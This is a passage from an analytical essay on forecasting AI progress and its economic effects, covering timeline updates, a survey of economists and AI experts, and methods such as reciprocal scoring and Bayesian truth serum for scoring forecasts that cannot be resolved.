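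His colleagues gave quite different answers. In August, Lifland's median for full coding automation was January 2030 and Halstead's was January 2029. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would come after October 2070. Forecasts range this widely even among people who work together and use the same model, and a scenario with one date can't convey that range.

The November change was the largest surprise. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for around 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. In the August gradings, AI's contribution to software research had been one of the measures furthest behind. The two measures are not the same,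 but the contrast shows how a single figure such as "75 percent of the predicted pace" can mislead when progress is behind the scenario on benchmarks but ahead of it on the change that matters most to its ending.

METR's estimate was rough, as METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Treating those limits in the same way gives an AI contribution of roughly 1.2 to 2.4. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4 percent chance of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for AI that can replace all human researchers. This is a standard way to update a model, but the forecast then depends on the few simulations the model had considered least likely, and the team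 had not worked out why the model was wrong. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) found many sceptics among those who responded.

The scenario's most important claims, about what happens once AI can do the research, are untested and may never be properly tested. Since August the team's forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and in November its members called for an industry-wide pause. If companies do pause, the forecasts will no longer apply.

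The team's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo doesn't predict that this will happen. Grading the scenario's dates as AI 2027's were graded would therefore measure how far governments and companies had followed his advice.

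## What do forecasters expect of the economy if AI progress is rapid?

AI 2027 describes both what AI will be able to do and what will follow from it, so a reader who doubts the ending may not know which of the two she disagrees with. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about them separately. They described three levels of AI capability in 2030, then asked people how likely each one was and what the US economy would look like under it. Their study is the most detailed attempt so far to find out whether people disagree about AI's capabilities or about its economic effects.

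### Three levels of capability

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and collected usable answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy (the "AI experts" below), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave extra weight to experienced and North American respondents.

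Economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour, superforecasters earned $60 an hour, and members of the public received $30 or $40 in total. There were also prizes of $100 to $500 for the best written reasons, but none for accuracy. Paying people straight away avoids the problem of money losing its value after a take-off, but it means that nobody earns more for being right. Prizes for good arguments may also favour forecasts that are easy to defend.

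| By the end of 2030, AI can handle | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Rapid advances in solar cells, using autonomous laboratories | Years of research in months or even days |
| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | Every job, better than any human freelancer |
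| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Housework | Unloading the dishwasher in some homes | Dishes in any US home, as fast as most people | Dishes and plumbing repairs in any home in the world |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it, and an ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human professional. Participants gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice of an expert panel at the end of 2030. This question is clearer than LEAP's earlier one about vote shares, but the answer is still a forecast of a panel's judgment. Participants also read in the instructions that LEAP's experts had given an average of 22.3 percent for rapid progress on the earlier question, which may have influenced them.

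On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6 percent and the public gave it 18.1 percent. These figures may be out of date. LEAP gave its own panel a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and the median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main study. The two panels had different members, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from economists changing their minds.

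### Growth, work and wealth

For the growth questions, forecasters predicted the average yearly growth of real US output over two five-year periods. The table gives each group's median forecast. The ranges run from the group's median 10th percentile to its median 90th percentile.

| | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
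| AI experts | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.0% (1.2–5.3) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) | 2.5% (1.0–5.0) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
| Public | 2.4% (1.0–3.9) | 3.5% (2.0–6.0) | 2.8% (1.0–5.0) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

No group's median is close to 30 percent, the threshold in the growth question. Growth of 3.5 percent would be high for the United States today but below the 4.1 percent it averaged from 1951 to 1973. If growth moved steadily from each forecast's earlier figure to its later one, the economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger under the economists' rapid-progress forecast than under their overall forecast. Without weighting, the economists' last figure would be 4.0 percent instead of 3.5.

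The participants expected larger changes in who works and who owns wealth. In January 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults were in the labour force, meaning they had a job or were looking for one. In 2023, the richest tenth of households owned 71.2 percent of the country's wealth.

| Median forecast for 2050 | In the labour force, overall | If rapid | Wealth of the richest tenth, overall | If rapid |
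|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 58.3% | 55.0% | 75% | 80% |
| AI experts | 60.0% | 54.0% | 75% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 58.2% | 54.6% | 74.5% | 75% |
| Public | 60.0% | 57.7% | 75% | 80% |

The United States last had a wealth share of 80 percent in 1939. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the economists' range for the labour force under rapid progress as 45.5 to 61 percent. Economists who forecast growth of at least 5 percent by 2030 under rapid progress gave a median of 46.6 percent in the labour force in 2050, compared with 58 percent among the rest.

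Karger and colleagues estimate that AI would account for about 10 million lost jobs. They subtract the economists' forecast for rapid progress, 55.0 percent, from their forecast for slow progress, 59.2 percent, and multiply the difference by 270 million adults. They acknowledge that AI may not cause all of this difference, because the two scenarios may differ in other ways. When they asked about policies, they avoided this problem by telling participants to judge each policy in isolation and ignore whatever might lead a government to adopt it. On that basis, the median economist expected retraining support to keep an extra 1 percent of adults in the labour force in 2030 if progress was rapid.

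### Why the medians need not add up

If a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, her overall expected growth is the average of what she expects in each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities. The economists' figures for 2025–29 seem to follow this rule. Their median forecasts were 2.0 percent growth with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate and 3.3 percent with rapid, so

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.5 percent,

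which matches their overall median. The AI experts' figures for 2045–49 don't. Their medians were 2.6, 4.0 and 5.3 percent, and on average they gave a 62 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress. Even if all of that 62 percent went to moderate progress, the weighted average would be 3.5 percent, but their overall median was 3.0.

This doesn't show that any forecaster was inconsistent, because the rule applies to means, and a group's medians can come from different people. Suppose three forecasters each give rapid progress a 50 percent chance.

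| Expected growth | If not rapid | If rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1% | 9% | 5.0% |
| Second forecaster | 2% | 3% | 2.5% |
| Third forecaster | 3% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Group mean | 2% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| Group median | 2% | 4% | 3.5% |

The overall mean is halfway between the two scenario means. The overall median is 3.5 percent, higher than the 3.0 percent midpoint of the two scenario medians.

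The median growth forecast can also be modest even when forecasters take the possibility of explosive growth seriously. For example, a forecaster who sees a 14 percent chance of 30 percent growth, and otherwise expects 2 percent, has a mean forecast of 5.9 percent but a median of 2 percent. The ranges in the growth table don't rule out such beliefs, since each is a median across forecasters and isn't affected by how extreme the most extreme answers are.

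Karger and colleagues invited the experts and superforecasters to revise answers that looked wrong. They excluded an answer only if the participant left the overall forecast outside the range of the three scenario forecasts. This test is fair because such a forecast is inconsistent whether it is a median or a mean. Other checks flagged answers that were merely unusual, including any growth forecast above 30 percent. Participants could keep these forecasts, but being asked to review them could have discouraged the few who agreed with Barnett. Together, the revisions and exclusions made the results slightly more conservative. For example, the superforecasters' forecast for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent.

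### Do economists disagree about AI or about its effects?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham compares published estimates of how much AI will add to growth. They include 1.5 extra percentage points a year from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. He concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, someone who expects little growth from AI mostly doubts that it will become very capable.

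Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread:

1. They fitted a bell curve to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, once for her overall forecast and once for her forecast under rapid progress.
2. From these two curves and her probability of rapid progress, they worked out the mean and variance she must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They dropped economists whose answers implied a negative variance, which is impossible.
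3. They pooled the results. This is like drawing a scenario at random, then an economist, and then a growth rate from her curve for that scenario. An economist who thinks a scenario likely has more weight in it.
4. They divided the total variance into uncertainty, which each economist has in her own mind, and disagreement, which exists between economists.

| Share of the variance in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Labour force, 2050 |
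|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the economy within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement among them. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what the economy would do at a given level of AI, which is the opposite of what Cunningham concluded. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) expected these to be the best available estimates for some while. It quoted a summary that attributed 5.2 percent of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities. That figure overstates the disagreement, because nearly all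 of it is each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

For 2025–29, disagreement about the economy has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points of growth, and disagreement about the scenario has one of about 0.08 points. The second is small because it is the spread in the economists' probabilities of rapid progress, about 8 percentage points, multiplied by the growth they expect rapid progress to add, about 1 point on average. If they had all expected rapid progress to add 10 points, the same spread in probabilities would have produced 0.8 points of disagreement, more than the 0.6 points for the economy. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect AI to have very large effects, even though he seems to be wrong about these economists.

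The method also combines slow and moderate progress, so it counts disagreement about which of those is more likely as disagreement about the economy. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress less than a 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60 percent. But their growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. A rough calculation suggests that separating the scenarios would move only one or two percent of the total variance, which would not change the result.

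A larger worry is that economists may have pictured different things under the same label. Karger and colleagues found that those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics, though they believe this had little effect on the results. But growth depends heavily on how much AI can do in the physical world, so two economists who seem to disagree about economics may instead be assuming different rates of progress in robotics.

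The researchers counted any growth above 10 percent as 10 percent, to stop a few outliers from dominating the variance. If a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance of 30 percent growth and otherwise expects 2 percent, the variance of her forecast is about 71, but the cap reduces it to about 6. The cap doesn't affect the medians in the growth table, but it removes most of the influence of anyone who expects a take-off. A quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more for 2045–49 under rapid progress.

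### Did the participants anchor on the past?

Karger and colleagues suggest that their participants may have relied too heavily on past growth, which the survey displayed in a graph beside the question. Growth averaged 2.4 percent over the most recent five-year period, and all four groups' overall medians for 2025–29 were 2.4 or 2.5 percent. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts the researchers collected for the same period were lower, between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The economists may have started from a forecast like those and added half a point for AI, or they may have based their answers on the graph. To find out, the researchers could hide the graph from a random half of participants in the next survey.

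The choice of dates could understate the effects that participants expected from rapid progress. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth period ends at the start of that year, before any of the abilities they describe has to exist. The later period starts in 2045, so a boom in the 2030s that ended before then would fall in neither period. Averaging over five years also hides short bursts, since one year of 30 percent growth and four years of 2.5 percent average only 7.5 percent a year.

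The 2050 figures are also hard to interpret, because progress that is slow until 2030 might speed up afterwards. One economist expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in every scenario. For someone who thinks this, the difference between the slow and rapid forecasts for 2045–49 mostly shows the effect of getting powerful AI earlier, rather than the effect of having it at all.

Some participants' beliefs were hard to express as growth rates. The survey told participants to enter −100 percent if human economic activity had ceased. One superforecaster did so for the 10th percentile because they saw a 40 percent chance of human extinction if AGI arrived. An economist entered −100 percent for the worst case and 20 percent for a world of material plenty, and remarked that the numbers became somewhat meaningless at that point. A bell curve describes such beliefs badly, and they barely affect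 a group median. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that some of those who forecast the most growth doubted that US output would still be a relevant measure, or that the United States would still exist.

### Bottlenecks against feedback

Economists who expected modest growth mostly argued that adoption would be slow. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. One noted that the median manufacturer had needed 50 years to switch to electricity. Power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build. An ageing population, less immigration and trade wars could cancel some of the gains. Several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10 percent, because none ever has.

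Forecasters also thought that work which still needs people would limit how much output could grow. Suppose people spend 60 percent of their working time on tasks that AI learns to do almost for free, and they all move to the remaining 40 percent. If every product needs both kinds of work, output can rise to at most 2.5 times its old level. How fast it gets there depends on how quickly employers make the change.

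| Share of work that still needs people | Maximum output, compared with before | Yearly growth if the change takes 20 years | If it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 times | 4.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 10 times | 12% | 58% |

The scenarios specify what AI can do but leave each participant to judge how quickly it is adopted, so the same technology can produce either ordinary or explosive growth. The economists expected fairly slow adoption. Under rapid progress, their median forecast was that generative AI would assist in 24 percent of work hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050.

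Believers in explosive growth reply that AI could also remove the bottlenecks by doing the research, building the robots and designing the factories. More output would pay for more AI, which would produce more ideas and more output. Karger and colleagues cite a review of growth models by Trammell and Korinek in which this feedback makes growth accelerate without a fixed limit if AI can automate both production and research. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give explosive growth about a 50 percent chance by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Some people in the industry expect it much sooner. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* mentions growth estimates of 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner.

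Some of these forecasts differ because they assume different AI capabilities. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who projects that AI will raise US productivity by 0.71 percent over ten years, with Anton Korinek, whose scenarios reach 18 percent growth a year. They could both be right, because Acemoglu's estimate covers only the tasks he thinks AI can realistically take over in the near term, while Korinek describes a world that already has AGI. A working paper from the Anthropic Institute, by Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), finds a similar range with a single model. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15 percent a year.

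That extreme scenario assumes the adoption that the economists in Karger's survey doubted. In it, AI does the work, whereas the survey's rapid-progress scenario only requires that AI be able to do it. This difference could explain much of the gap between 15 percent and the economists' 3.3 percent for 2025–29, but it is a weaker explanation for 2045–49. One economist estimated that a new technology takes two to four decades to affect productivity. If so, some of the gains from the AI of 2030 should have arrived by 2050. To defend 3.5 percent for the late 2040s, an economist would have to assume lasting bottlenecks, even slower adoption, or a boom that has already passed.

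### Other conditional forecasts

LEAP asked a similar question about all advanced economies between 16 June and 7 July 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects these economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050, compared with an average of about 2 percent over the past two decades. The median expert also sees a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10 percent. The forecast for developing economies is close to 6 percent, about the same as their growth in the 2000s. Some participants thought AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and deprive poorer countries of their usual route out of poverty.

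The 3.5 percent forecast came from economists alone, so the increase to 5 percent a few months later doesn't show that experts raised their forecast. When LEAP asked its whole expert panel the US question in February, the median for 2045–49 under rapid progress was already 5.0 percent. Economists made up only 23 percent of that panel, and their own median was 4.0 percent.

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions, measures time from the arrival of AGI instead of from a calendar year, so the period over which growth is forecast can't end before AGI exists. But the outcome then depends on when AGI arrives. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2028 has to picture the economy of 2033, while one who expects it in 2060 has to picture that of 2065, so they may give different answers even if they agree about what AGI does. Unless they say otherwise, the questions also assume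 that AGI has not caused human extinction, so the answers are a poor guide to what to expect from AGI overall, but a better one to how people would live if they survived it. The two forecasts of world output per person after AGI come from too few people to compare with a survey of hundreds.

### Which of these forecasts can anyone score?

The overall forecasts for 2025–29 can be scored in 2030, when the US government publishes the growth figures. The scenario probabilities can be scored only after an expert panel decides, at the end of that year, which scenario occurred. Of the three conditional forecasts, only the one for that scenario will be scored. The economists themselves estimate only a 14 percent chance that this will be the forecast for rapid progress. If the panel chooses moderate progress, nobody will learn whether the economists or the AI experts were right about the economy under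 rapid progress.

Even if AI progress is rapid, a single growth figure won't clearly show whether economists or AI experts forecast better. For 2045–49, the economists' median forecast was 3.5 percent and the AI experts' was 5.3 percent. Suppose each forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which roughly matches the economists' range. Growth of exactly 5.3 percent would then be only about 1.4 times as likely under the AI experts' forecast as under the economists'. Growth of 15 percent would be far more informative, but mainly as evidence that both groups had been wrong.

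The estimate of 10 million lost jobs can't be scored, because it is the difference in jobs between an economy with rapid AI progress and one with slow progress, and statisticians can measure at most one of them.

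## How can forecasts be scored when the answer comes too late or never?

Nobody will ever observe those 10 million lost jobs, but organisers could still pay economists to estimate them and judge each estimate against other people's. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide forecasters with good records into two separate groups and pay each member according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. They can pay as soon as the forecasts are in, so it doesn't matter whether anyone will be able to measure the outcome or what a dollar will be worth after a take-off. The method works only if the two groups have no easier way to agree than looking for the truth.

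### Anna, Bob and Charlie

Karger and colleagues, who proposed the method in *Reciprocal Scoring*, explain it with an example. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, separately estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If all three answers match, each forecaster wins a large prize. Otherwise, nobody wins.

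If Anna expects the other two to say 500 million, she should say it too. But if she expects them to say 0, her best answer is 0, and she can skip the modelling. Agreement on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing her answer alone. The organisers can't reject answers given without modelling, because they don't know which number careful work would produce.

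Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by adding assumptions. Anna always does the work, and the prize is large enough to justify it. Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the tournament does the work, even if they don't know who. Everybody believes that people who do the work will reach the same answer. Bob then knows that answering 0 or 100 million can't win, so he does the modelling too.

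One diligent person has this much power only because the prize is all or nothing. In a real tournament, the prize depends on the distance from a team's median. If eleven members of a team of twelve say 0, the median is 0 whatever Anna says, and the other team does best by saying 0 too. So more than half of each team must be diligent, and the other team must expect this. Astral Codex Ten's blog post on the method, *Mantic Monday 11/15*, makes a similar point about skill. Good forecasters who know that many others are weak will predict the weak forecasters' answer, and everyone will converge on it. Superforecasters can solve this problem because each knows that the others are good and that the others know this too.

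The last assumption is that careful people reach the same answer, but that answer may be wrong. If every serious model of pandemics used the same faulty death rate, all three forecasters would say 500 million and win the prize.

### Private information, collusion and expected bias

A forecaster who has read a revealing article in a little-known language has a reason to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each person on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that everyone misses it is 28 percent for a team of 12 but only 0.5 percent for a team of 50. Whoever finds it must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. With AI, the most useful private information is often about unreleased models, and confidentiality agreements may keep it from everyone on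 the other team at once.

Public information causes a less obvious problem. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model, a forecaster who cares partly about the truth and partly about the prize does best by reporting her own estimate. But the model assumes that forecasters start with no shared view. Suppose instead that they all know a published growth forecast of 2.5 percent, and each has also done private research. One forecaster's research points to 8.5 percent. She trusts the two sources equally, so her honest estimate is 5.5 percent. She doesn't know what the others' research shows, but she knows they have all seen the published figure and are reasoning about her in the same way.

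| How much forecasters care about the prize, compared with the truth | Her best report |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.5% |
| Equally | 4.5% |
| Four times as much | 3.5% |
| They care only about the prize | 2.5% |

In the last row, everyone repeats the published figure and private research is a waste of time. Karger and colleagues suggest larger prizes to encourage effort, but when a public forecast is well known, larger prizes also give people a stronger reason to copy it.

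A forecaster may also misreport her beliefs because she expects the other team to be biased. If she thinks they are too optimistic about pandemics, she can expect a better score by reporting an optimistic number herself. Karger and colleagues answer that this stops being a good strategy when everyone on the other team has a strong record. Their argument is more convincing for oil prices than for AI, where some participants think even people with excellent records are badly wrong.

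Two friends on different teams can collude by agreeing on a number and skipping the research. Organisers can keep team membership anonymous, monitor the discussions, or score people against several teams or randomly chosen individuals. Astral Codex Ten doubts that these measures would stop a dedicated cheat, but adds that people could probably cheat in any tournament and that most tournaments get by anyway. Forecasters can now also coordinate without contact by asking the same AI system and copying its answer.

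### A test on questions that had answers

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on an online survey platform. They excluded people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave impossible answers, which left 1,284 participants. Each participant forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. They gave five percentiles for each quantity, from the 5th to the 95th.

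Every participant earned $5, and five people in each of three groups won another $100. In the Brier group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the real outcomes. In the reciprocal group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, Karger and colleagues chose the winners at random. The table shows error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower numbers are better.

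| Group | People | Median error, central forecasts | Median error, all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the central forecasts, the reciprocal group did almost exactly as well as the Brier group (*p* = 0.40) and clearly better than the control group (*p* = 0.001). The two groups with incentives also worked about equally hard, with a median time on the survey of 44 minutes in the reciprocal group and 41 in the Brier group, compared with 37 in the control group.

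The reciprocal and Brier groups had similar scores, but each score has a standard error of 0.05, so the reciprocal group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 better than the Brier group to 0.15 worse. The whole benefit of Brier scoring over the lottery was only 0.19. Reciprocal scoring might therefore work as well as Brier scoring, or it might lose much of that benefit.

When all five percentiles were scored together, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group (*p* = 0.03). The difference may have little to do with judgement, because the measure, which adds up the squared distances between the outcome and each percentile, isn't a proper scoring rule. A forecaster gets the best expected total by putting all five percentiles on her average estimate, as if she had no uncertainty. The Brier group's typical range was narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on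 the other two, so it may have scored better by appearing more certain.

The more serious limitation is that the reciprocal group had to match superforecasters who were themselves competing for accuracy on questions that would resolve within weeks. Participants also read in the instructions that the best way to match the superforecasters was to be accurate. The experiment shows that people try about as hard to match a well-informed panel as to match reality, but not what happens when two groups have only each other to match and neither will ever learn the answer.

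### Ranking policies that nobody could test

The second study came closer to that situation. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks, the forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, both as things stood and if the government immediately adopted any one of eleven policies or two combinations of policies. They worked alone for the first four days, then shared research within their teams. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the squared distance between her forecasts and the other team's medians.

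The table gives some of the pooled estimates for 2020, along with later research that Karger and colleagues cite.

| Policy | Deaths avoided | Later research |
|---|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order | 48,000 | |
| Three-week stay-at-home order alone | 27,500 | Weak evidence of an effect in several studies |
| Federal mask mandate alone | 20,750 | Strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities |
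| Closing schools | 15,000 | |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | Among the weakest evidence of any policy |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | Bans on gatherings above 30 were among the least effective policies |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | |

The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They also recognised that policies overlap. The three policies in the first row would prevent 64,750 deaths if their separate effects added up, but the forecasters expected them to prevent 48,000 together.

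The forecasters disagreed most clearly with later research about the stay-at-home order, which they considered the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order they described was stricter than many that governments issued. Astral Codex Ten suggests that researchers measured what such an order added to existing restrictions, while the forecasters counted its total effect.

Agreement with research is also weaker support than it seems. Astral Codex Ten says even a perfect match wouldn't have been very impressive, because a sensible forecaster might find the best paper and report its results. The same is true of agreement between the teams, because they had access to the same epidemiological models and news stories.

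Afterwards, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15 percent on average. The most common reason was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Four respondents expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they knew something the other team didn't.

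### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a method called Bayesian truth serum, which needs neither an outcome nor a panel of superforecasters. Respondents give their own answer to a question and predict what share of people will give each answer. They earn points for predicting the shares well. They also earn points if their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted, according to the formula

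ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean.

Honest answers score better because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose a large group of experts is asked whether AI will ever cause a year of 30 percent growth. They all believe that the case for it is either strong, persuading 60 percent of experts, or weak, persuading 20 percent, and before studying it they consider these equally likely. An expert who is persuaded should now think the case is 75 percent likely to be strong, and so expect 50 percent of the group to say Yes. An expert who is not persuaded should think it is one-third likely to be strong, and so expect 33 percent to say Yes.

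| | Share who say Yes | Average predicted share | Points for Yes | Points for No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case is strong | 60% | 43% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| The case is weak | 20% | 36% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

A persuaded expert can expect 0.11 points for saying Yes and −0.19 for saying No. An unpersuaded one can expect −0.28 for Yes and 0.05 for No. Both have the higher expected score when they answer truthfully, even though nobody will check the answer.

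The method can also reward a well-informed minority, which reciprocal scoring doesn't. Prelec and two colleagues later illustrated this by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say Yes. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong, so they predict many Yes answers, and No turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Someone who knew about an unreleased AI model could be rewarded in the same way if enough other respondents knew about it too.

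Truth serum works only if there are many respondents who expect one another to be honest and agree on how opinion would divide in each case. Sceptics and people worried about AI probably don't agree on this, since they disagree about how persuasive a good argument for explosive growth would be and who would accept it. Truth serum also asks for people's honest opinions, which can still be wrong. Karger and colleagues cite an experiment in which truth serum made answers to online surveys more honest, though few respondents could work out why it should.

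### Peer prediction

Truth serum is a form of peer prediction, which scores each person's answer by comparing it with other people's. In a simple version, the organisers convert each answer into a forecast of what another respondent will say. With the same experts, they would treat a Yes as a 50 percent forecast that a randomly chosen colleague says Yes, and a No as a 33 percent forecast of the same thing. They then use the colleague's answer to calculate the forecast's Brier score.

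| | Expected Brier score if she says Yes | If she says No |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded expert, others honest | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Unpersuaded expert, others honest | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Any expert, when everyone else says No | 0.25 | 0.11 |

Lower scores are better, so an expert does best by answering honestly if her colleagues do. But the experts would all score even better if they ignored the question and said No, as in the last row. The organisers also have to know the experts' shared beliefs in advance to choose 50 and 33 percent.

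More elaborate versions reward people for agreeing on the same question and subtract how often they agree across different questions, so someone who always says No gains nothing. This requires many similar questions, which are easy to find for photographs or restaurant reviews but hard to find for the first year of explosive growth.

### Resolving to a later forecast

A question can also resolve to the later judgment of someone better informed. In an experiment described in *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, forecasters predicted what a researcher, Elizabeth, would conclude about various claims after about 45 minutes of research on each. They earned more the further they outperformed the group's combined forecast. This method can save a lot of expert time if Elizabeth investigates only some of the claims and the forecasters don't know which. But the forecasters are scored against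 her verdict rather than the truth, so it helps them to know her habits as well as the subject.

Markets can do the same over much longer periods. Astral Codex Ten considers a market on whether the United States will have a larger economy than China in 2100. Few people would lock up their money for that long, since even doubling it over 80 years is a poor return. The operator could instead run a series of five-year markets. The market opening in 2095 would resolve to the real answer, the one opening in 2090 would resolve to the 2095 market's price on 31 December 2095, and so on back to the present. If later traders will know everything today's traders know, the best forecast of the later price is today's best estimate of the probability.

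An ordinary market already works partly like this, because traders can sell their shares at any time. But a series can magnify the gain from a small disagreement with the price. A trader who thinks the true probability is 52 percent when the price is 50 expects to gain only 4 percent in five years. If she could bet on whether the next market's price will be between 50 and 55 percent, she might double her money. The operator would then have to convert the prices of such bets back into a single probability for the previous market. Astral Codex Ten suggests doing this by averaging the midpoints of the ranges.

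A self-resolving market pays forecasters without waiting for an outcome. After each forecast, the operator randomly decides whether to close the market. Once it closes, the operator pays most of the earlier forecasters according to how close their forecasts were to the last one. Each person sees the forecasts before hers, so the last forecaster should be the best informed. The design assumes that she reports honestly, although there is no later forecast to compare hers with.

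For questions about transformation, the last market in the series has the greatest influence. If its traders value a dollar after an economic take-off at a tenth of its ordinary value, they would price a take-off they believe is 20 percent likely at about 2.4 percent, as with the scoring rules for individual forecasters. Traders in the market before that would predict the 2.4 percent price, and so would traders in every earlier market back to today's. For human extinction, the last price should be zero. A series of markets therefore shortens the wait for payment but passes the last market's distortion back to the first. Reciprocal scoring avoids this because none of its payments depends on the final outcome.

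### When everyone makes the same mistake

All these methods have trouble with errors that forecasters share. A group's random mistakes tend to cancel out in its median, but a mistake everybody makes becomes part of the target.

This happened in the COVID-19 study, where two of the forecasts had answers. The pooled median for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the median forecaster gave only a 5 percent chance of more than 300,000 deaths. Almost 317,000 people had already died by the end of September. If the other team's median was near the pooled one, a forecaster who correctly predicted the 2020 total would have missed her target by about 100,000 deaths and earned a smaller bonus. This error needn't have spoiled the ranking of policies, because if a virus kills a third more people than expected, every policy can save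 more lives while their order stays the same.

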